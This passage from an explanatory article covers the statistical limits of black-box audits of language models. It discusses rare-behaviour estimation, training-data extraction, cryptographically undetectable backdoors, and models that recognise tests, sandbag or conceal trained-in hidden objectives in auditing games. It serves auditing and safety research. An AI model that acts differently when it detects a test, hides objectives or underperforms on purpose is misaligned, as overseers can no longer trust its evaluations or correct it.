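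Pope and colleagues then studied three real modifications. The table shows the average number of hypotheses that passed over three runs.

| Modification | Personality statements (135 hypotheses) | Sentence completions (50) | Common misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

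Editing the facts had surprising side effects. One edit changed a person's place of death to Tirana, the capital of Albania. Afterwards, the model often switched to politics related to Albania or the Soviet Union, even when the prompt was about an entertainer. A conventional test that measured only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" detected almost no change in the model's personality.

The zero for the Harry Potter model suggests that the method isn't prone to false positives, but it doesn't directly measure the false positive rate, because those two models do differ. The results also depend on which language model rates the answers. When Pope and colleagues replaced the rating model, the average number of passing hypotheses about the edited facts fell from 29 to 14 with one replacement and to 17 with another.

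A hypothesis can also pass when only part of it is true. Suppose the hypothesis is that the new payment assistant writes shorter explanations and is more suspicious of new payees. If only the first part is true, the ratings could still separate the two versions well enough for it to pass.

Because the threshold is strict, the method misses some real differences. With 120 ratings, the strongest of 135 hypotheses needs an AUC of about 0.68 to pass if no others do, and with 400 ratings it needs about 0.60. Suppose a behaviour appears in 20% of one model's answers and never in the other's, and the ratings of all the remaining answers are random. The AUC would then be 0.60, so the method could miss even a behaviour this common.

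### What a passed test supports

If a test finds no difference between two models, that result applies only to the prompts used. In the commercial audit, Fireworks AI's version of Llama 3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia passages but failed on coding problems and general instructions. The Harry Potter model looked unchanged on personality statements but not on sentence completions.

The payment company could make the same mistake with a random sample of its own requests. Suppose two versions of the assistant differ only on duplicate invoices, which make up 1% of requests. A sample of 100 requests would contain no duplicates 37% of the time, and one or two duplicates would rarely be enough to show a statistically significant difference. The company should therefore test duplicates and other important cases separately and sample several answers to each.

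Even on the prompts tested, a pass rules out only differences that the test had enough power to detect. If two versions each approve 219 of 300 requests at the same amount, the observed difference is zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −7 to +7 percentage points. Reporting this interval is more informative than reporting that the test found no difference. If the company needs to show that the approval rates are within 2 points of each other, it needs an interval no wider than −2 to +2 points, which takes about 3,800 answers from each version if both true rates are 0.731.

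## Behaviours too rare to show up in a sample

A sample of 300 answers will usually miss a mistake that the payment assistant makes once in a thousand payments. At a company that processes a million payments a year, the assistant would still make that mistake about a thousand times each year.

Suppose the mistake is revealing another customer's bank details. It may be a rare answer, meaning that every request has a probability of 0.001 of producing it. Or it may come from a rare prompt, meaning that one request in a thousand contains some unusual wording that makes the assistant reveal the details every time. The overall rate is the same in both cases, because it averages over all requests x:

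$$P(\text{mistake}) = \sum_x P(x)\,P(\text{mistake} \mid x)$$

If the mistakes are rare answers, sending one request 10,000 times would produce about ten of them. If they come from a rare prompt, it would almost certainly produce none, because the chosen request probably lacks the wording that triggers them. The investigator should therefore draw 10,000 different requests at random from the company's real traffic and send each one once, which would produce about ten mistakes in either case. Repeating the requests that went wrong would then show which explanation is right, because a rare answer will hardly ever recur, whereas a rare prompt will trigger the mistake every time.

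### What a clean sample rules out

If a behaviour has probability p, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)^n. When a sample contains no occurrences, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 runs the bound is 0.99%, so the company could see no mistakes in 300 payments and still have almost 10,000 in a million. If all 300 runs used the same request, the bound applies only to that request. If the investigator drew 300 requests at random from real traffic, it applies to the average mistake rate across that traffic.

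Solving the same expression for n gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. Estimating the behaviour's probability takes far more runs, as the table shows.

| Probability of the behaviour | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Runs for a relative standard error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 99,900 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 999,900 |
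| 0.000001 | About 3 million | About 100 million |

A behaviour's rate is still very uncertain after a single occurrence. If the behaviour appears once in 299 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 0.01% to 1.9%.

### Memorised text that greedy decoding misses

Rare answers matter most when one is enough to do harm. A language model may have memorised a phone or card number from its training data, and someone who can check candidate numbers elsewhere needs the model to produce the right one only once. Researchers usually measure memorisation by giving a model the start of a training text, decoding greedily, and checking whether the output matches the rest exactly. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) replaces this yes-or-no test with a probability.

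They call a text (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n independent samples have a probability of at least p of including an exact copy of the rest. If a single sample is an exact copy with probability q, this means

$$1-(1-q)^n \ge p, \quad\text{or}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-q)}$$

In one example, Pythia 12B received the first 50 tokens of a training text. The correct token was the model's most likely token at 49 of the next 50 positions and its second most likely at the other. Greedy decoding took the wrong token there, and its output then diverged from the original. Sampling at temperature 1 from the 40 most likely tokens reproduced all 50 tokens with probability 0.162, so about 17 samples would have a 95% chance of including a copy.

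Someone who can read token probabilities can calculate q in a single pass by multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens. Hayes and colleagues confirmed on 250 texts that this calculation agreed with the results of drawing 1,000 samples. Someone who receives only text has to estimate q by sampling.

The team then tested 10,000 texts from the Enron emails, which were part of the models' training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B, while sampling extracted more as the number of samples grew, up to 9.04%. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%.

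Some matches in the higher figures could be coincidences, because a model sampled enough times can produce text it never memorised. To check, the team tried to extract 10,000 emails that the model had not seen. With 500,000 samples per text and p set at 0.9, Pythia 2.8B produced 0.3% of the unseen emails and 4.4% of the training texts. Memorisation therefore explains most of the matches at this setting. Reaching 9.04% takes more samples, which would also produce more coincidences.

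Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk from someone who gets only a few attempts. At p = 0.5, Pythia 2.8B needed more than 17 samples per text to match its greedy rate. The two measures can also rank models differently. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than the similar-sized GPT-Neo 1.3B, but a lower rate under sampling for any number of samples at the same p.

#### Copies with small changes

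Counting only exact copies misses outputs that are nearly identical to the original. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) also counts copies that differ from the original by at most five single-token insertions, deletions or replacements. Llama 1 13B reproduced one passage of *The Great Gatsby* exactly with probability 0.143. Including near copies, the probability was at least 0.716.

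Nobody can add up the probabilities of all near copies one by one, because a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants with at most two replaced tokens. Sampling works, but takes about 100,000 samples per passage if the total probability is 0.001. Cooper and colleagues build the text one token at a time. At each step they extend every partial text with its 40 most likely next tokens and keep the 20 most probable results. At the last step they add up the exact probabilities of all the candidates within five edits of the original. The total may be too low but not too high, since the search may have discarded some near copies. This method takes about as much computation as 20 samples.

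The search works because a memorised passage consists mostly of tokens that the model ranks first. For a 50-token passage to have a probability of 0.001, the geometric mean of its token probabilities must be about 0.87, and at most nine of its tokens can be ranked lower than first.

The drawback for an outside party is that the search needs the probabilities of the 40 most likely tokens after any text the investigator chooses.

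The table shows how many of 10,000 Wikipedia passages in OLMo 2 32B's training data the model could reproduce. For sampling, a passage counts if the model generates it with a probability of at least 0.001.

| Test | Exact copies | Copies within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Sampling | 1.42% | At least 2.57% |

For Wikipedia text written after the training data ended, the rates were close to zero. With Llama 2 70B, the search found 1,606 passages of *The Great Gatsby* that fell below the threshold when only exact copies counted. Near copies typically differed from the original by as little as a space after a dash, and one such copy had a probability of 0.777. A common behaviour can therefore look rare if the investigator defines it too strictly.

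### Forecasting the riskiest prompts

Finding rare prompts requires many different requests, but testers can learn more from each request than whether it caused a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each request's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a sampled answer to it shows the behaviour. They use these measurements to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of requests.

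Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one request in n exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, suggests that

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

for large n. Jones and colleagues estimate the constants C and k from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in their sample.

Suppose one payment request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. Then −ln Q falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a reduction of a third for a tenfold increase in requests. If the trend continues, two more tenfold increases reduce it to 4.1. One request in 100,000 would then have an elicitation probability above 0.017, or about one failure in 60 attempts. The company could make this forecast from 1,000 requests without seeing a single failure.

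Small risks also add up. If 10,000 requests each have an elicitation probability of 0.0001, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk too.

To test the method, they had a language model write up to 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances or procedures. They measured the requests' elicitation probabilities on several Claude models, then used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, although 72% were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 others, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of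 ten.

A simpler method that fits a curve to all the elicitation probabilities, including the typical ones, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Forecasts of the tail are therefore better when they are based on the riskiest requests rather than average ones, but they are still rough.

Most of these tests used log-probabilities to measure how likely a model was to give a particular harmful answer. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts were off by only 0.17 orders of magnitude, probably in part because the highest probabilities were much larger, which left less room for error on this scale. An outside party could use this version, but the test took at least a million answers. A request with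 an elicitation probability of 0.001 would usually produce no failures in 100 answers, so the investigator could not tell it from a harmless one.

### Reaching rare prompts in stages

An investigator can also search for rare prompts while tracking how rare they are. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) do this in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* with RareTrap, a method that needs only text from the model under study.

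The probability of a rare prompt is undefined until the investigator specifies a distribution of prompts. RareTrap draws 200 random numbers from a normal distribution and converts them into a prompt of 40 tokens, using the lists of numbers that represent tokens in a second language model. Small changes to the random numbers change only some of the tokens. Eshra and colleagues call the second model a surrogate, but they use it only to generate prompts and don't fit it to the outputs of the model under study.

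In one test, the behaviour was writing an answer of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing time. The test used Nemotron-Nano-9B, an open model from Nvidia, with prompts from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. Of the answers to the first 1,000 prompts, the longest 100 had at least 637 tokens each. RareTrap then made small random changes to the numbers used to generate the prompts for those 100 answers. It rejected any change that brought the answer below 637 tokens, and continued until it had a new set of 1,000 prompts. The longest 100 answers in this set had at least 1,267 tokens each. RareTrap repeated the procedure from there, and 93% of the answers in the third set reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of an answer that long is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.93, or 0.0093.

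This took 2,800 prompts. The same number of independent prompts would have produced about 26 such answers, enough to estimate the probability with a relative standard error of about 20%, so RareTrap saves few prompts at this level of rarity. It could save more for rarer events. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, RareTrap estimated a probability of 0.000335 from 3,700 prompts. The same number of independent prompts would have produced only about one such answer.

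Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four configurations. In each, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% confidence interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities covered by these comparisons. They also warn that ties, such as several answers of the same length, can bias the estimates.

The estimate depends heavily on which model supplies the prompts. When Nemotron-Nano-9B supplied its own, the estimate rose from 0.0093 to 0.545. Eshra and colleagues treat these as two different quantities, because each supplier defines a different distribution of prompts. Neither figure estimates how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use, because the prompts are made by converting random numbers into tokens rather than written by customers. But models can be compared fairly if they are all given the same prompts.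 With prompts from Qwen3-0.6B, the probability of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens ranged from 0.0013 to 1 across ten open models.

The open models used greedy decoding, so their results reflect only rare prompts. The two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, sampled their answers, so their estimates reflect both rare prompts and rare answers.

### What access to the model's internals adds

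Researchers who have a model's weights can study much rarer events. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* estimates the probability that a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice, for tokens where this probability is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, which is too few to estimate such small probabilities by ordinary sampling.

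The best methods in that study used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more likely, then weights them to correct for the change. An input that is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution as under the original counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. The methods chose the new distribution using gradients, which show how changing each input token would affect the logit of the target token.

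Importance sampling still has to find inputs that produce the output, which may be impossible. The paper gives the example of a model that computes the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. The paper therefore also tested activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal activations or logits and calculates how much of it falls where the model would output the target token. This did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling.

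Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, developed a new version of the activation method that searches the activations in stages, much as RareTrap searches prompts. They found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and that the earlier activation method tended to overestimate their probabilities. The new method had less bias, but its errors varied more between tokens. It generally did better when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the earlier method could do better because it tended to err towards overestimates.

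Importance sampling can also estimate how often a model gives rare answers to a fixed prompt. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 method by Angell and co-workers that alters a model's activations to make harmful answers more frequent. The method then reweights those answers to estimate how often the unaltered model would give them.

### When the unseen tail breaks the pattern

Forecasts of rare events assume that a pattern in the more common cases continues into the rarer ones. Jones and colleagues extend a line through the ten riskiest requests, and activation extrapolation extends a fitted distribution. With RareTrap, researchers observe the severe behaviour directly, but they can find it efficiently only if prompts that cause milder versions help guide the search towards prompts that cause severe ones.

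Suppose one payment request in 50,000 contains a phrase that always makes the assistant reveal bank details, while all other requests follow the pattern in the earlier example. A sample of 1,000 requests has only a 2% chance of containing the phrase, and the elicitation probabilities of the other requests provide no evidence of it. The forecast of the highest elicitation probability among 100,000 requests would still be 0.017, but there is a 0.86 probability that at least one of them would contain the phrase, making the actual highest probability 1. A staged search could also miss the phrase if requests containing part of it looked no worse than others. The next section covers deliberately hidden triggers, whose designers would try to create this situation.

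The evidence that tails continue smoothly covers a limited range. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts only for sets of requests up to about 1,000 times as large as the sample and drawn from the same source. They expect the method to extend to billions of requests but did not test this. Real attackers may also change their requests in response to a model's answers.

Both studies that used access to model internals tested only models with one, two or four layers, on inputs whose tokens were drawn independently. Parulekar and Liu traced some of their largest underestimates to a fitted distribution that didn't match the tail of the real activations. Their reference values are also uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times across the 4.3 billion random inputs used to calculate its reference value, so the relative standard error is about 48%.

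An investigator with 100,000 requests can partly test the assumption by fitting the pattern to 1,000 of them and comparing the forecast with the highest elicitation probability among the rest. Good agreement would support forecasts on that scale. But a phrase that occurs once in ten million requests would probably be missing from both parts of the data, and the check would then give the same result as if the phrase didn't exist.

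## What output samples cannot determine

With enough samples, an investigator can tightly bound the rate of a behaviour that never appears, and will eventually find even a phrase that occurs once in ten million requests. More samples don't help when two different systems give every output with the same probability. For example, samples can't determine a model's logits if the temperature is unknown, or the original probabilities of tokens removed by truncation. Some questions about how a system works and what it prefers can't be answered from samples for the same reason.

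### Different mechanisms with the same outputs

*Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) treats the random numbers used in sampling as inputs that the observer can't see. Once those numbers are fixed, a language model is deterministic. A coin toss is similar, because how the coin lands depends on details of the throw that nobody measures. Someone who sees only the results therefore can't distinguish a model that answers "Heads" half the time from a fair coin.

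Suppose the payment assistant's software draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each request. One version approves if the number is below 0.731, and another approves if it is above 0.269. The two versions give opposite answers for 54% of the random numbers, but both approve 73.1% of the time. An auditor could never tell the versions apart from the answers alone, but could if they also knew the number drawn for each request.

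### One random choice or many

Sometimes a different kind of query removes the ambiguity. Suppose one model chooses "always yes" or "always no" at random at the start of each conversation, and another flips a coin at every question. If the investigator asks one question per conversation, both models answer yes about half the time, and running more conversations won't distinguish them. Asking two questions per conversation will, because only the second model ever answers yes to one and no to the other.

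| Two answers | Chooses once per conversation | Flips at every question |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 50% | 25% |
| Yes, no | 0% | 25% |
| No, yes | 0% | 25% |
| No, no | 50% | 25% |

A single mixed pair rules out the first model. If the second model is running, the chance that seven conversations all produce matching pairs is 1/2⁷, or about 0.8%. What we can identify from outputs therefore depends on how the query is designed as well as on the model.

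To tell the two models apart, the investigator has to look at the answers from both turns together. Simmons suggests extending his approach to longer conversations by splitting them into single turns and assessing each one. That would reveal the difference between the models only if the investigator compared the second answers separately for each first answer, because both models answer yes 50% of the time overall in the second turn.

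Intermediate cases can require longer conversations. Suppose each conversation has its own probability q, and the model answers yes to each question in it independently with that probability. The chance that m answers in the same conversation are all yes is the average of q^m over conversations. Asking one question per conversation therefore reveals only the average of q, while asking two also reveals how much q varies.

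In one model, q might be 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability. In another, it might be 0, 0.5 or 1 with probabilities 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8. Conversations of up to three questions have exactly the same distribution of answers under both models. With four questions, the chance of four yeses is 16.0% under the first and 17.2% under the second.

Longer conversations cannot show whether a model chose yes or no by coin flip before the conversation began, or flipped the coin at its first answer and then repeated that answer. The second is a realistic possibility, since a language model's earlier answers are part of its input. If the service lets callers write the earlier turns, the investigator can insert a "no" that the model never gave. A model that repeats its earlier answers will then always answer no, whereas one that chooses in advance will still answer yes half the time.

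### Preferences and systematic errors

If the payment assistant refers 2% of small payments, it might be making occasional mistakes, or it might prefer to have a person check a few at random, and its answers would be the same in either case.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy π. An observer sees only the policy, so any pair that satisfies

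$$p(R) = \pi$$

is a possible explanation. For every policy and every reward function, some planner satisfies this equation. The proof is short, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and produces π regardless. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation can't help.

Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward, and find that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be:

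- The agent has no preferences and just follows π.
- The agent is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what it does.
- The agent is perfectly irrational and always does the opposite of what it wants.

Every explanation must contain enough information to generate π, and these three contain almost nothing more. A sensible account of a person's biases would probably be longer, because it would have to specify many details. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim qualitatively and present it as a conjecture.

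Simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible explanation from its mirror image, in which both the planner and the reward have the opposite sign. For the payment assistant, let Δu be how much more it values approving than referring, and let β be how strongly its values guide its choices:

$$P(\text{APPROVE}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,\Delta u}}$$

The approval rate determines only the product βΔu. A rate of 0.731 fits β = 1 and Δu = 1, but it also fits β = −1 and Δu = −1, which describes an assistant that would rather refer the payment but usually picks the option it likes less.

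Random-utility models, such as the Bradley–Terry model, resolve this by assuming that β is positive, so that agents choose better options more often. This assumption makes the order of the preferences identifiable, as well as the utility differences up to a common scale. But it can mislead when errors are systematic. If the assistant reads "4.500" on a European invoice as four and a half dollars and approves it, the fitted utilities will show a preference for European invoices.

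More specific assumptions can help. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work in which Evans and co-workers model particular biases, such as overweighting immediate rewards, and infer them together with the preferences. In the invoice example, the investigator could rewrite the amount as "4,500" and see whether the approvals stop. But calling the original approvals mistakes still requires assuming that the assistant is trying to treat equal amounts alike. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and argue that people must share some of them because people often agree about what others want.

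Internal access can supply some of the missing evidence. In an example from the same paper, Alice calls in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win money and think she has the better hand, based on the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think he has the better hand, based on his confidence. Someone who could read her decision procedure could check whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour, if they knew what each variable stood for.

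An investigator can still predict the payment assistant's answers from its approval probabilities alone. But someone who wants to correct the assistant's mistakes without changing its aims also needs to distinguish the two.

### Backdoors that no feasible search can find

Output samples may also fail to reveal a behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a loan classifier. The company could plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the classifier's answer when the input contains a secret signal. It could then sell applicants a small change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

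The backdoor uses digital signatures. A secret key lets its owner sign any message, and a public key lets anyone check a signature but not produce one. The backdoored classifier treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the company chose. Otherwise it answers exactly as the original classifier would.

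The guarantee assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but much of modern cryptography depends on it. If such functions exist, nobody without the secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the two classifiers differ, because that would amount to forging a signature. Ordinary accuracy tests will therefore give the same results for both.

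This limit applies only because the number of queries is limited, since an investigator with unlimited queries could try every possible signature. But if each message had one valid 128-bit signature, finding it at a billion attempts per second would take about 5 × 10²¹ years on average.

Someone who could inspect this classifier might notice the signature check, although they couldn't produce an input that triggers it. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even a test with access to all the weights and training data. To plant one, the company follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. These constructions apply to simple networks with one hidden layer and need stronger cryptographic assumptions.

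The bank may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that adds random noise to the input and averages the classifier's answers, so that small changes to the input have little effect. Rounding loan amounts to the nearest $100 would destroy a signature in the last two digits. Both defences fail if the company hides its signal in larger changes.

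Attackers install many backdoors in language models by poisoning the training data with examples of the trigger and the desired response. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this method can't give an attacker the same advantage if the trigger rule enters training only through the labels of the examples. The model then has to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could learn it by repeating the training, and an attacker can't install a rule this way if it is too hard to learn.

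Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof. The attacker's and defender's success rates rose together when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard to learn.

This result offers little help to an outside party. Kaneko assumes that the defender can inspect the model and already has labelled examples of triggers, but an investigator with only black-box access may be unable to find a first trigger. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who alter the weights directly or choose the randomness used in training.

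### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave differently in response to an ordinary cue, such as a sign that someone is testing it. Suppose the payment assistant approves 40% of duplicate invoices in normal use, but none when it recognises a request as a test. If it recognises 80% of test requests, the investigator will measure an approval rate of 8%. Sending more test requests will make this estimate more precise, but the investigator still won't be able to tell whether the rate in normal use is 8% or 40%.

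*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can recognise tests. Each model was asked up to five questions about where each transcript came from, using 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. The AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

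The highest AUC in a 2025 benchmark by Needham and co-workers was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent transcripts. The two benchmarks used different transcripts and questions, so comparing their scores doesn't show how much models have improved. Writing style can also distort such scores. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a real-use transcript explained 11% of the variation in how test-like the transcript seemed, and they partially corrected for this.

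Other researchers have looked inside models for the distinction between tests and real use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the ability to detect tests increases with model size, roughly following a power law. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on the activations of six models could separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer of each model.

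A model that can recognise a test may not act on it. Li and colleagues measured only whether models could recognise tests when asked directly, but they also summarise evidence that models mention being tested without being asked. Apollo Research saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention it less than 1% of the time, so the lack of a mention is weak evidence that a model hasn't recognised a test.

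The clearest evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour comes from experiments that require internal access. Li and colleagues report that several teams changed safety-relevant behaviour by altering the activations associated with this recognition. An outside party can't do this, but can try to make tests resemble normal use. If test requests come from the same distribution as real ones, with the same instructions and tools, the model cannot tell them apart. The payment company can achieve this by reviewing a random sample of its assistant's real decisions. This is much harder for an outsider without access to real requests, or for situations that are rare or too dangerous to create.

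### Whether auditors need internal access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors should be able to see more than outputs. A finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but, without further assumptions, can't rule out failures. The results also depend on which inputs the auditors think to try. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Auditors also can't study the parts of a system separately, so if the payment assistant refuses a request, they can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it.

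With access to the weights and activations, auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, which is often far more efficient than trial and error. They can also fine-tune the model to see whether it has harmful abilities that earlier training suppressed. Casper and colleagues recommend giving auditors documentation, training data and the results of internal tests as well.

Internal access could also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues consider an auditor who suspects that a model panders to users' political views. If no classifier could predict from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, this would be stronger evidence against pandering than sampled answers. A successful classifier would not prove that the model panders, because a model can represent a user's politics without acting on them.

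Behavioural evidence is valuable partly because it measures the effects that users experience. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box tests are easy to repeat, work whatever the model's internal design, and are guaranteed to reflect the system's behaviour in practice. The last claim is too strong for models that recognise tests. But the paper defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more, so it is largely compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument.

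#### Evidence from auditing games

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden flaw and others try to find it. Marks and co-workers ran one in 2025 with a model trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four auditing teams found it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without access to it failed. The game is therefore clearer evidence that auditors benefit from access to training data than from access to weights or activations, but this evidence is limited because only one team failed.

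*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes another game, in which auditors had to identify models that hid their abilities during tests. The auditors correctly classified one of five models using outputs and activations, and two of five when they could also train the models.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues made the comparison on a larger scale in *AuditBench* (2026). They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. An automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each version 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour. The table shows some of the results.

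| Tools | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Outputs | 35.5% |
| Chat and continuations of raw text | Outputs | 58.0% |
| Chat and messages written in the user's role | Outputs | 53.2% |
| Chat and answers with a chosen opening | Outputs | 51.6% |
| Chat and activations altered to encourage honesty | Internals | 22.3% |

In the three most successful methods, another language model wrote many varied prompts for the investigator. Without this help, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. One hidden behaviour was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Ordinary chat rarely revealed it, but when the investigator had the tested model write messages in the user's role, some of these users claimed to work at Anthropic. With this clue, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

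Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models that was easiest to audit. On the hardest group, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often had useful evidence from a tool but failed to draw the right conclusion, so a more capable investigator might gain more from internal access. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model without one.

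The most successful methods also need more control than many commercial services allow. The caller must choose the opening of an answer, have the model write the user's messages, or remove the chat format. Anthropic already rejects chosen openings on its recent models. An auditor restricted to ordinary chat could use only the method in the first row of the table, which missed the hidden behaviour in almost two-thirds of runs.
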